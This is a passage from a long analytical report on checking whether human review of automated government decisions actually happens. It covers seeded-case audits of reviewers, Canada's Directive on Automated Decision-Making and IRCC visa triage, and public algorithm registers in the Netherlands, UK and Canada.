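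An auditor can get more direct evidence about reviewers by recording their judgements before they see the software's recommendation. If the software recommends refusing 30% of applications, a reviewer who reads nothing and enters "refuse" at random 30% of the time will agree with it in 58% of cases, and one who always enters "approve" will agree in 70%. A reviewer who reads the files and is right 90% of the time will agree in 86% of cases, if the software is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A few hundred cases are enough to tell these patterns apart. The test fails if reviewers can look up the recommendation elsewhere before recording their own judgement.

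The auditor can also randomise when reviewers see the machine's recommendation, showing it before they judge in half the cases and after in the other half. If they catch 70% of planted errors when they judge first and 30% when they see the recommendation first, seeing it early lowers their detection rate by 40 percentage points. Medical researchers have measured this effect with a related design. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on contract penalties, reports that in a 2023 study of 40 clinicians diagnosing torn knee ligaments from MRI scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

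An auditor can compare logs without running an experiment. The auditor first decides which document a given type of decision depends on, such as the medical record for a refusal on clinical grounds, then matches the log of opened documents with the log of decisions, case by case, and counts the decisions made before anyone had opened that document. If an insurer refused 2,000 requests in a month and nobody had opened the record in 1,400 of them, then 70% of the refusals had no real review. This count has no sampling error, because the logs cover every case. However, reviewers may have read the record in a way the system didn't log, such as in a preview pane or on paper, so the auditor should watch a few of them at work to learn what the system records.

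Opening a record does not prove that a reviewer read it. An auditor can test this with a seeded case in which the fact that makes the recommendation wrong appears only deep inside the record and not in the software's summary. A reviewer who gives that fact as the reason for an override has read the record. An auditor who comes once a year may also find that half the evidence has gone, because the EU's AI Act, as Bauer notes, will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months.

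### How many seeded cases are enough

Seeded cases reveal nominal review quickly. A reviewer who approves everything will miss five seeded cases in a row, while one who catches 60% of errors has about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of missing all five. In the earlier example, 14 reviewers shared 10,000 cases a month. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, each would get about 21 seeded cases a month, so five would take roughly a week.

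Five straight misses should prompt a closer look, not a verdict. If 14 reviewers each catch 60% of seeded cases, there is a 13% chance that at least one of them misses the first five through bad luck, and repeating the test every week makes false alarms routine. Adding five more seeded cases mostly solves the problem, because such a reviewer has only about a one-in-10,000 chance of missing all ten. The result also depends on how hard the cases are, so an auditor can try them out beforehand on people who certainly read the files. If those readers catch 90%, a reviewer of similar skill who reads the files would have a one-in-100,000 chance of missing five in a row.

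Showing that review is good takes far more cases than showing that it is absent. To demonstrate a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a reviewer has to catch 59 out of 59 seeded cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Allowing one miss raises the number of cases to 93.

| Catch rate to demonstrate (95% confidence) | Seeded cases with no miss | Seeded cases with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
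| At least 60% | 6 | 10 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |

Many excellent reviewers will also fail the strictest of these tests. Someone who catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching all 59.

Ranking reviewers against each other is even harder. Using the airport data, Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers rather than luck. They needed about 100 false images per officer to reach 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, the usual recommendation is at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching those two levels took an average of 214 and 481 images. At 21 seeded cases a month, an office would need about ten months to reach 0.8 and almost two years to reach 0.9.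 The number of images needed also rose as officers improved, because people who all score close to 100% are hard to tell apart.

An office should also record false alarms. The airport's system kept no usable record of them, so an officer who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. The mammogram study included cancer-free images to measure false alarms, and the radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of those images in routine work.

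### Objections to planting false cases

False cases could do harm in a live system. A fictitious applicant can't lose a benefit, but the office could pay one out or leave false records in a database that others rely on. To avoid such harm, the hospital gave its test mammograms invented names and numbers and kept them out of official reports. Hundl and colleagues describe how the Houston laboratory limits its fingerprint tests to property and nonviolent crimes because it searches prints from those cases only in a local database, which keeps test prints out of the state and federal ones. Its DNA analysts compare profiles with an internal list to keep test samples out of the national database.

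Reversing the machine's recommendation on a real application is riskier than inventing an application. If the reviewer misses the error, the applicant will be wrongly refused unless the block works, and will wait longer even if it does. Fictitious cases are better wherever the auditor can make them convincing, though they take up about 3% of reviewers' time at the airport's rate.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that officers at one international airport rated a sample of false images, and 34% of the images showed visible artifacts, an unrealistic scenario or both. At the airport in the four-year study, scores on false images rose over time, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from improved skill and how much from familiarity with the images. That airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year. Buser and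 colleagues advise replacing more when average scores approach 90%, starting with the easy ones.

Reviewers are less likely to recognise a test when testers take care over the details. None of the radiologists reported noticing an inserted mammogram. The Houston laboratory copies the packaging, paperwork and wording of police submissions, and its analysts recognised only 51 of the 973 blind tests submitted between 2015 and 2018. Pistillo and colleagues still expect such tests to overstate how often reviewers catch real errors, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. That bias makes a good score less convincing and strengthens the evidence from a bad one, especially if the reviewer knew that the office plants errors.

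When instant feedback confirms that a bag contains no false weapon, officers may wrongly conclude that it contains no weapon at all. An office could avoid this by giving feedback at the end of the week instead of after each case.

Staff may reasonably object to the surveillance. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores, although many officers see too few false images for a reliable individual result. In an office, a low catch rate may be due more to the employer than to the reviewer, who can't find much in 86 seconds. And advisers may stop overriding if they expect to answer for each override, as the Polish job centres illustrate. These are good reasons to report results for teams, use individual results for training, and consider whether the caseload is the cause before blaming anyone. Hsu and colleagues list labour protections among the conditions for their own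 test, but don't work them out. Telling staff that seeded cases exist, without saying which they are, seems a fair compromise. The airport officers knew about the false images, and the radiologists had consented to take part in a study.

The hardest objection is that the auditor may not be independent. An organisation that chooses and pays its auditor can favour one who plants obvious errors, and managers who know which cases are false can warn the reviewers. In Houston, a quality division separate from the laboratory sections prepares most of the tests and reports directly to executive management. This keeps analysts from marking their own work, but the division is still part of the organisation it tests. Outside assessors depend on the organisation in other ways. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment of a frontier AI company so far, most of the decisive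 evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety dropped out of the scope midway.

Hsu and colleagues have not yet decided who would qualify as an independent assessor in their scheme, which conflicts of interest would disqualify someone, or whether a central registry should spot-check the results. The most obvious conflict arises when an organisation chooses and pays its own auditor. A regulator could remove it by appointing the auditor and funding the fee through an industry levy. The regulator could also fix the audit's scope in advance, keep the list of seeded cases from management, and require that any later cut in scope be published. Without such safeguards, a high catch rate reported by an auditor the organisation pays deserves little more trust than one reported by the organisation itself.

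### When nominal review pays

Even a good test is a weak deterrent if audits are rare. The office that needs 14 reviewers and employs two saves roughly $800,000 a year, at about $67,000 per missing reviewer. If it has a 5% chance of being audited in any year, and an audit has an 80% chance of detecting nominal review, its chance of being caught that year is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. Nominal review is then profitable unless the penalty exceeds $800,000 ÷ 0.04, or $20 million.

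More frequent audits sharply reduce that figure. If the regulator audits a quarter of organisations each year, the penalty has to exceed only $4 million. The quality of the test matters just as much. An auditor who looks only at policies and training records might detect nominal review 10% of the time, and at a 5% audit rate the necessary penalty would then be $160 million. The calculation assumes an organisation that cares only about expected costs and can pay any penalty. Fear of bad publicity would lower the figure. An organisation that would go bankrupt well before paying $20 million can disregard the part of the penalty it couldn't pay, so frequent audits are the only realistic deterrent for small organisations.

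The law may also limit how large a penalty can be. Bauer's September 2026 paper models that limit for penalties written into contracts rather than for regulators' fines. In the model, a company sells work done by AI and promises that capable people stand behind it. Clients can't see whether this is true, so the company pledges to pay a set sum if the work fails and the client can prove it. The pledge must be at least the client's loss divided by the chance of proof, so if that chance is 50%, the company must pledge at least twice the loss. The pledge must also stay within what the company can afford and what courts will enforce.

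Courts in the United States generally limit such clauses to the loss itself. English courts have allowed more since 2015 if the clause protects a legitimate interest. Bauer takes four times the loss as the English ceiling, based on a case about default interest. The central assumption is that a court will accept keeping human oversight capable as a legitimate interest only if such pledges could distinguish capable companies from the rest. That depends on how much the parties expect courts to enforce, so the legal ceiling depends partly on what the parties expect it to be.

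This implies two stable outcomes for England in the model. If the parties expect courts to enforce more than about 1.77 times the loss, their expectations rise to four times the loss. If they expect less, their expectations fall to compensation for the loss alone, and no pledge can then show that the human reviewers are real, because proof is never certain. The United States and Austria have only the lower outcome in the model. England could fall to it too if insurance were withdrawn for long enough, and restoring the insurance would not by itself bring back the higher outcome. Companies could avoid the problem by drafting the payment as something other than a penalty, so the harm can't exceed the cost of doing that.

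Bauer had a computer check the proofs of the model's core, so those conclusions do follow from the assumptions. The assumptions are less secure. Bauer acknowledges that no known court has accepted maintaining human capability as a legitimate interest, and a single contrary ruling would remove the higher outcome in that country. The threshold is 1.77, but other plausible inputs put it anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.2. Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy and has published a book on the subject, and declares both in the paper.

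The simpler part of the argument holds without these assumptions. If a client has a 4% chance of proving a failure, the pledge would have to be 25 times the loss, far above the English ceiling in the model. A ceiling of four times the loss is enough only if the client can prove at least one failure in four, and few clients could do that without seeing the reviewers' logs or the results of an independent test.

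## What does Canada's directive require of human reviewers?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments, has a binding *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that took effect in April 2019. The directive's requirements, including those for human involvement, get stricter as the stakes rise. Before a department starts using an automated system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines whether a person must make the final decision, who must approve the system, and how much training staff receive.

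The directive covers systems that make or support decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as decisions on permits, benefits and public service jobs. The Secretariat explains in its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, and that it covers software that only scores an application or summarises it for the officer.

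The directive covers about 97 institutions, but it has large gaps. The tax agency is exempt because of its founding law. National security systems are also exempt, though the Secretariat encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department changes them significantly, and departments can apply to a government review board for exceptions.

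### From questionnaire to impact level

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, according to the May 2026 page for the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Questions about data carry the most points (55), followed by impact (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The total score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The last column below converts the percentages into points, rounding to the nearest per cent.

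| Level | Likely impact | Share of maximum score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | 0–43 |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 |
| III | High | 51–75% | 86–127 |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 128–169 |

The score therefore measures much more than the stakes for the person affected. A system with the maximum points for impact and type of decision, and none elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which puts it at Level II, where no person has to take part in the decision. A real system with such serious effects would almost certainly score some points for its data and design, but it would need 26 points beyond the 60 to reach Level III.

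Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, privacy and ways to appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of those points, or 62, its risk score is reduced by 15%. For example, a benefits system with a risk score of 95, or 56% of the maximum, would be at Level III. The reduction would lower its score to about 81, or 48%, and move it to Level II, where the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. Any system with a risk score from 86 to 100 can drop a level this way.

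The scoring lets a department use a good privacy assessment in place of an official who reads the file, though the assessment is not an adequate substitute. A reasonable argument for the discount is that it rewards departments for consulting people and testing their data.

The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so on risk questions a department that never investigated a possible harm can score lower than one that investigated and found it. Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, once when design begins and again before launch, and publish the second version. They provide documentary evidence only on request.

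### What each level requires

Appendix C of the directive attaches obligations to the levels. In the 2023 version, the main ones were:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide without direct human involvement | Same as Level I | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
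| Training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a way to verify completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |
| Publication before launch | Impact assessment | Impact assessment, and peer review or a summary | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |

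Much of the last row comes from the 2023 revision. *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a message from the government's chief information officer, lists publishing both documents before launch among the changes.

A promise of human review contains five claims, and the 2023 wording for Levels III and IV guarantees only the first, that a person was present. The training requirement supports competence. The wording doesn't guarantee that the official sees the evidence, has time to read it or can disagree without penalty, and the directive doesn't define an intervention point. An official who clicked "approve" on every recommendation would satisfy the final-decision rule as written. Even at Level IV, the directive requires only one person, whereas the EU requires two for some biometric identifications.

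Peer review can't fill this gap, because it takes place before launch. The experts can examine the software and the plans for using it, but at that point no official has reviewed a live case.

### What the fourth review changed

The Secretariat reviews the directive every two years. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a presentation for consultation, one stated goal was to increase and verify departments' compliance. The proposed wording appeared in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). These are the proposals that bear on human involvement, monitoring and publication:

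| Subject | 2023 directive | November 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement, Levels I and II | System may decide without direct human involvement | Same, but people take part in quality assurance and can override the system |
| Human involvement, Levels III and IV | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision | People also review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override it |
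| Overrides | No specific duty to record them | Departments document overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use them to correct problems |
| Monitoring | Departments monitor outcomes on a schedule | They also look for unfair outcomes and human rights breaches, and the chief information officer monitors how departments apply the directive |
| Compliance reports | None | Departments send the Secretariat a summary before launch, and the Secretariat publishes an annual overview |
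| Training | None at Level I, courses from Level III | Training for each role at every level, recurring from Level III |
| Approval, Levels I and II | None | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme |
| Peer review | Covers the system, and a journal article can replace it | Also covers the impact assessment and supporting documents, with no journal alternative |
| Public notice of automation | From Level II | At every level |

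The draft would also require departments to explain to applicants they refuse how officers used the system's output. That could give applicants something to contest, although an officer can paste a standard sentence into every letter. However, the draft dropped the duty to release the government's own source code.

The second and third rows matter most for checking human review. The 2023 text required a person to decide, while the draft required a person to review, which at least on paper rules out approving a result without examining it. The duty to document overrides would provide the numerator of an override rate. However, the Secretariat proposed it among protections for people with disabilities, as a way to record system failures, so the log was meant to reveal software faults rather than inattentive officials.

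Some of these proposals clearly became part of the directive. The Secretariat's May 2026 page cites a reporting clause, 6.5.2, and a duty to approve impact assessments, neither of which was in the 2023 text. The page also lists the clause on gender-based analysis (a study of effects on different groups) as 6.3.8, formerly 6.3.6, so the revision added two clauses before it. The override clause may be one of them, since the draft put it there, but the numbering alone doesn't prove this.

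Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada. Both the 2023 text and the draft required a human to make the final decision at the top two levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper from November, still describes this requirement as current, though it cites the 2023 text.

### A visa system at Level II

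The federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses software to sort visitor visa applications. According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, the software began as a 2018 pilot on online applications from China. On 24 January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced that it was extending the tool to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. It promised that officers would make the final decision on every application, that only an officer could refuse one, and that the system would never recommend a refusal. IRCC had released the impact assessment three days earlier, according to the Open Government Portal, the government's public data site.

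Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared that assessment with what applicants wrote on the discussion site Reddit. The assessment put the system at Level II, which corresponds to a score of between 26% and 50%. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the software only triages applications and makes only positive determinations. It describes the process roughly as follows:

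1. The software sorts applications into tiers by complexity.
2. It automatically finds some applicants eligible for a visa.
3. An officer checks whether those applicants are admissible, meaning that nothing such as a criminal record bars them from Canada. The officer can reopen the question of eligibility if something turns up.
4. Officers decide the eligibility of everyone else, and only they can refuse.

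At Level II, the directive does not require any of the officer involvement that IRCC promises. The department could therefore break its promise and still comply fully with the directive's human involvement requirement, so evidence of compliance doesn't show that it kept the promise.

The promise that "an officer makes the final decision" also covers less than it seems to. When the software finds an applicant eligible, the officer who makes the final decision deals with a different question, and perhaps nobody has considered eligibility. This arrangement favours applicants and is probably a sensible use of officers' time, but it leaves a large part of the case to the software.

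According to the assessment, officers don't see the triage rules or the results of the system's analysis, so they can't simply anchor on a score when deciding whether to refuse an application. This protection may be incomplete, because an officer who knows that the software approves routine applicants can infer something when it hasn't approved a particular applicant.

Hiding the analysis from officers also changes what an override rate would mean. Officers can't knowingly overrule a recommendation they never see, so the only clear override left is to reopen an automatic finding of eligibility, which can only hurt the applicant. A high rate would show that officers were catching undeserving approvals, but the rate could be zero even if officers read every refused file carefully. To check refusals, an auditor would need the access logs or a blind second review.

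The assessment covers the triage software but not every tool an officer may use. Since 2018, IRCC has also used Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that condenses visa files into simplified views. Das and colleagues report that immigration lawyers objected to generic refusals that seemed disconnected from the evidence applicants sent, and worried that officers relied on the condensed view. IRCC says Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions.

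That answer would not settle whether the directive applies to Chinook. Under the Secretariat's guide, the directive covers summaries of client information for officers deciding on eligibility, whether or not AI produces them. But Chinook was in use before the April 2020 cut-off, so the directive would apply to it only if IRCC has significantly modified it since. Whether the officer opened the full file, which matters most to a refused applicant, may therefore depend on a tool that the published assessment does not cover.

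The peer review doesn't answer this question either. According to Das and colleagues, it was mainly about modelling methods, not how officers decide. Canada's National Research Council prepared the review in 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* entry that the review does not cover everything the directive considers. The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree, for its transparency and endorsed retraining it every three months. They suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

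### Records that stay inside the department

Neither the 2023 directive nor the 2024 draft requires departments to calculate or publish review times, override rates or the number of reviewers.

Two existing duties might have produced such evidence. The first is to document the decisions of automated systems to support monitoring and reporting. In the visa case, the assessment describes audit trails, change logs, access controls and a log of overrides. If these record which files officers opened, they could be used for the comparison described earlier, between the documents opened and the decisions made. But Das and colleagues found repeated notes in the assessment that many of the supporting materials are not public, so an outsider can learn that a log exists but not what it contains.

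The second duty is to publish information on how effectively and efficiently a system meets the programme's objectives. If the objective is faster processing, a department can comply by reporting shorter waits. Departments have also had little help with this duty. The Secretariat's page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* still listed guidance on it as "upcoming" during the consultation that ended in January 2025, more than five years after the directive took effect.

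IRCC could publish a useful report on the visa system without revealing the triage rules. For each tier, it could give the number of applications, the hours officers spent on them, the refusal rate and the share of refusals in which the officer had opened the full application. It could also report how often officers reopened an automatic finding of eligibility. Some of these figures might help applicants game the system, but the hours spent and the share of applications opened would not.

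### Who has complied, and who checks?

By December 2023, the immigration department (IRCC) alone had published seven impact assessments, according to its *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry. They include assessments of the visa triage system and a tool for sponsored spouses and partners living in Canada, both at Level II. Open Government Portal records show that the Canada Border Services Agency released an assessment in November 2024 for Remote Reporting, a programme that uses a smartphone app and facial recognition, and that IRCC published one for study permit extensions on 12 November 2025.

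Counting published assessments doesn't show which ones are missing without a list of all the systems that should have one, and the 2023 directive did not require such a list. Canada's AI Register lists 409 systems, but not all of them necessarily need an assessment, because the directive covers only systems involved in administrative decisions. Checking one department at a time is more promising. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the department's tools, what each does, what officers still do and whether the assessment is complete. If other departments published similar lists, outsiders could compare them with the portal.

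It is hard to show that an older system's assessment was published late. The visa tool was affecting applicants from 2018, and its assessment was published in 2022, but the pilot began before the directive, and the rules on when to publish were looser until the 2023 amendments. Since those amendments, launching a system without a published assessment has clearly breached the directive.

The 2023 directive allows the Treasury Board to penalize breaches with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act, the law on federal financial management, and refers to separate consequences for institutions and for individuals. The 2024 draft removed this passage as redundant because a broader government policy already covers it. However, a breach can be penalized only if someone notices it, and before the fourth review departments had no duty under the directive to send the Secretariat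 a compliance report.

The new summary only partly helps with this. The official responsible for the system approves it, so it is a self-certification. The department submits it before launch, when there are no real cases, so it can show that the design includes a review step and that staff have had training, but not that officers used the step. The draft did not require a second report once they had.

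The directive requires departments to preserve the government's right to access and test the software for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so, even when a vendor owns it. It has no matching provision for the people who review the software's output. An auditor could use the access rights to measure the software's error rate, but the directive doesn't require the seeded cases or second reviews that would reveal the officers' catch rate.

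### The case for grading by impact

The government's main argument for a graduated rule is that checking a routine permit extension as thoroughly as a decision to remove someone from the country would waste effort. Canadian administrative law already requires more procedural fairness for more significant decisions, as the directive notes. In testimony to parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, similarly argued that different uses cause different kinds of harm and need different requirements.

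There is also a practical argument for allowing some decisions to be openly automated. In *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), IRCC explains that identifying simple applications, such as those from some people it has approved in the past ten years, shortens processing times and automates repetitive sorting. If the directive required an officer to confirm every easy approval, officers would likely click through thousands of them quickly and have less time for difficult files. Calling those approvals human decisions would be less honest than openly automating them.

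Critics mostly object to how the government measures impact and what follows from it. Das and colleagues point out that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a written explanation, which leaves little room to describe how a system affects people in practice. Level II, or "moderate", impact implies effects that are reversible and short-term. On Reddit, one applicant described processing times rising from around 210 days to more than 390. Another wanted her parents with her when she gave birth, and feared that a second refusal would damage their chances later. A visa granted after the birth would not undo their absence. These posts show why applicants may not see the effects as moderate, although, as the researchers acknowledge, they are not a representative sample. They also can't establish that the triage software caused any delay.

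Casovan, speaking from inside the system, said that departments implementing the directive wanted to know what standard they had to meet, but nobody had developed one. For example, two departments could satisfy the requirement for "specific human intervention points" with very different amounts of human attention. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission to the fourth review, called for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. Safeguards at that level seem excessive for visitor visas, but continuous monitoring would address the weakness of checks that end at launch. In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues warn that disclosure can become "performative" compliance if it leaves out human discretion and training.

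The lack of a standard for human review is a more serious objection to the directive than its use of graduated requirements. Graduated requirements are defensible if they are demanding at the top, but Canada's top two levels require a human decision without requiring evidence that the human considered the case. The directive could require more of this evidence at higher levels. Departments might have to publish override rates and review times for Level III systems, and Level IV systems might also have to pass an independent test with seeded cases. Departments already calculate the impact level, so the only new work would be measuring the review.

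## Do public algorithm registers show whether review happens?

An algorithm register collects in one public place information that an organisation would otherwise disclose system by system, if at all. Each entry follows a standard form that lists the system's name, purpose, data sources and developer, and the body that uses it. Many forms also have space for a few lines about the people involved. A register could therefore include figures that stay inside departments under Canada's directive, such as hours of review or override rates. In practice, organisations write their own entries, and those that mention reviewers describe what the reviewers are supposed to do.

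### How the registers compare

Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish registers, as Das and colleagues note. Both launched theirs in 2020, with a section on human oversight that gave a written explanation of how staff supervise a system. Amsterdam now also publishes in the Dutch national register, where it had 69 entries in June 2026, compared with 45 for Utrecht and 28 for Rotterdam.

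The national Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 and 471 in July 2025. The law doesn't require organisations to take part. In September 2025 the Dutch interior ministry told parliament that a legal duty was not yet appropriate (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). It preferred to develop standards that auditors could check, though ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. Without a duty, an absence from the register is hard to interpret. Maastricht and Deventer have joined but published nothing, and Gouda has not joined, but any of the three may be using algorithms that affect its residents.

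The British equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form that the government made mandatory for central departments in 2024. It includes questions about the decisions people take, how they can review the tool's output, and what training they need.

Canada's AI Register is the newest of these. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced it on 28 November 2025, with over 400 systems from 42 institutions. The Secretariat assembled it from existing government data, which departments validated, and left out AI built into low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Scassa counts 23 data categories per entry, with English and French versions of the same category counted separately. The categories cover users, developer, vendor,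 status, capabilities, data sources and expected results, but not human review.

| Register | Is entry compulsory? | Place for human involvement | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No legal duty | "Human intervention" field | A description |
| United Kingdom | Yes, for central departments | Field on human decisions and review | A description |
| Canada | Not under the 2023 directive | No dedicated field | Passing mentions in some entries |

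The Dutch form is the most useful of the three to test closely, because it has a specific field for human intervention and anyone can download the whole register as a spreadsheet. According to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024), every new description has had to follow one fixed publication standard since February 2024. An archive also saves the website daily. A researcher could therefore code the human-intervention field in all 1,450 entries, or compare archived pages to see whether an organisation has quietly weakened its promise of human intervention.

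According to the same notes, suppliers provide templates that municipalities can use to fill in their entries faster. This may make the field less informative, because a supplier can explain how its software works but can't know how long a caseworker in a particular town spends on a file. If dozens of towns adopt the same wording about human intervention, the register will contain their promises but very little information about reviewers.

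### A visa entry, claim by claim

The Dutch foreign ministry uses software to help process short-stay visa applications. According to the Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision* entry, the software applies simple if-then rules to compare each application with the ministry's records and with profiles, which are sets of characteristics drawn from past applications. A match counts as a "hit". The software produces advice for the official handling the case, including on how intensively to examine it.

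The ministry revised the entry in March 2025 and again in February 2026. In the March 2025 version, which the register translated automatically into English, the human-intervention field has two sentences. The ministry first states that it "is and remains up to the decision-maker" to choose the next step and decide whether to grant the visa. It then concludes that there is "thus (meaningful) human intervention."

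That conclusion doesn't follow, because the first sentence is only a claim that officials have formal authority, which advisers in the Polish job centres also had. The entry contains several other claims about the officials' role, but a reader can check few of them.

| The ministry's claim | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|
| An official grants or refuses the visa | Partly. A decision letter can show who formally decided, but not what that person read |
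| The algorithm is never a ground for refusal | Partly. An applicant can read the grounds in the letter, but not learn whether the advice led the official to look for them |
| The human intervention is meaningful | No. The entry gives no review times, workload, training or override rate |
| The ministry monitors whether officials follow the advice blindly | No. It gives no results, frequency or threshold |
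| It has assessed the tool's effect on human rights | No. One field says the assessment has been done, another that it will follow |

The most valuable claim is that the ministry compares officials' final decisions with the algorithm's advice to see whether they approve or reject automatically. This implies that the ministry holds something close to an override rate. Publishing the result would be an improvement, but it could not settle whether officials review cases, because the advice covers how closely to examine a case as well as what to decide.

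Suppose that 10% of applications have a problem that justifies refusal, whether or not the software recommends a close examination. A close examination finds 90% of these problems and a light one finds 40%. Officials will then refuse 9% of the applications recommended for close examination and 4% of the rest. The recommendation more than doubles an applicant's chance of refusal, even though officials do not follow it blindly and every refusal rests on a real problem they found. The ministry overlooks this effect when it calls the algorithm's impact "minimal" on the basis that the advice is never a ground for refusal. To detect the effect, the ministry would have to give a random sample of applications the same level of examination regardless of the advice.

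Another passage in the entry counts against the claim of meaningful review. The ministry says it needs the algorithm because officials cannot manually access all the relevant information for an application. They therefore depend on the software for part of the evidence and can't fully check its advice against the sources.

The register entry doesn't say how many officials decide these applications, so outsiders have had to find that number elsewhere. IamExpat's *Algorithm used for visa applications can lead to discrimination, Dutch minister warned* gives a figure of 118, citing the newspaper NRC. If each official reviews for 120 hours a month, as assumed earlier, 118 officials would have 14,160 hours between them. If they received 50,000 applications a month, the average review could last at most 17 minutes. The actual maximum depends on the number of applications, which the entry also omits.

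The ministry gives 2017 as the system's start date, but DutchNews.nl's *NL uses potentially biased algorithm for visa applications* (2023) reports that the ministry had been scoring applicants since 2015. The two dates may refer to different versions of the system.

### Missing information in other entries

The visa entry is fuller than many. In 2026 the Auditdienst Rijk, the Dutch central government's internal auditor, examined 37 entries from ten national organisations. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), the organisations had almost always completed the administrative fields correctly, but most of the substantive fields departed from the publication standard. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

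The auditors also found that organisations used the field for weighing pros and cons almost entirely to list pros. The visa entry likewise lists more careful, efficient and objective decisions as benefits of the algorithm, and mentions no drawbacks. An organisation that describes its own software this way is unlikely to volunteer that its reviewers are rushed.

Some systems are never registered. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of them called this a blind spot. Staff were also not always sure whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it. The review takes place in the organisation using the algorithm, so a developer's account of it would be second-hand.

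In a companion study, the same auditors looked at how eight organisations manage their algorithms. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Organisations may therefore leave register entries blank or one-sided as much because they have never calculated figures such as the catch rate as because they prefer to hide them.

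*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das and colleagues, 2026) covers all 409 systems in Canada's register. The researchers tabulated the structured fields, then analyzed the descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms that covers the technology, the bureaucratic process and human discretion. One researcher did the initial coding and refined the codes in discussion with the other three. The team recorded both what the entries contained and what was missing from them.

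The counts describe a register of mostly internal tools:

- 86.3% of the systems are designed for government employees.
- 21.4% use personal information, and 24.4% do not specify their data practices.
- 44% are still in development and 39% are in production.
- Departments built 43.3% in-house and bought 38.1% from vendors. Microsoft alone supplied 46 systems.

Das and colleagues conclude from the descriptions that the register obscures the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that people need to use these systems. Departments promise less work and faster processing, but rarely explain how staff learn to interpret an output or recognise a failure. The most striking example is Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that ranks possible matches and raises security flags on travellers. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry includes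 hardly anything on how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is a hint or an order to stop someone.

This finding is qualitative. The researchers did not count how many entries mention human review or calculate how often independent coders would agree. Some entries do mention people, such as the one for the border agency's security screening tool, which specifies that final decisions remain with humans. Many of the omissions are harmless, because translation tools make no decisions about anyone and systems in development have no live cases to review.

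The omissions are also predictable, because the form had no field for describing review and so most departments didn't describe it. Adding a field wouldn't guarantee a useful description. The Dutch register already has one, and the visa entry shows how little an organisation can put in it.

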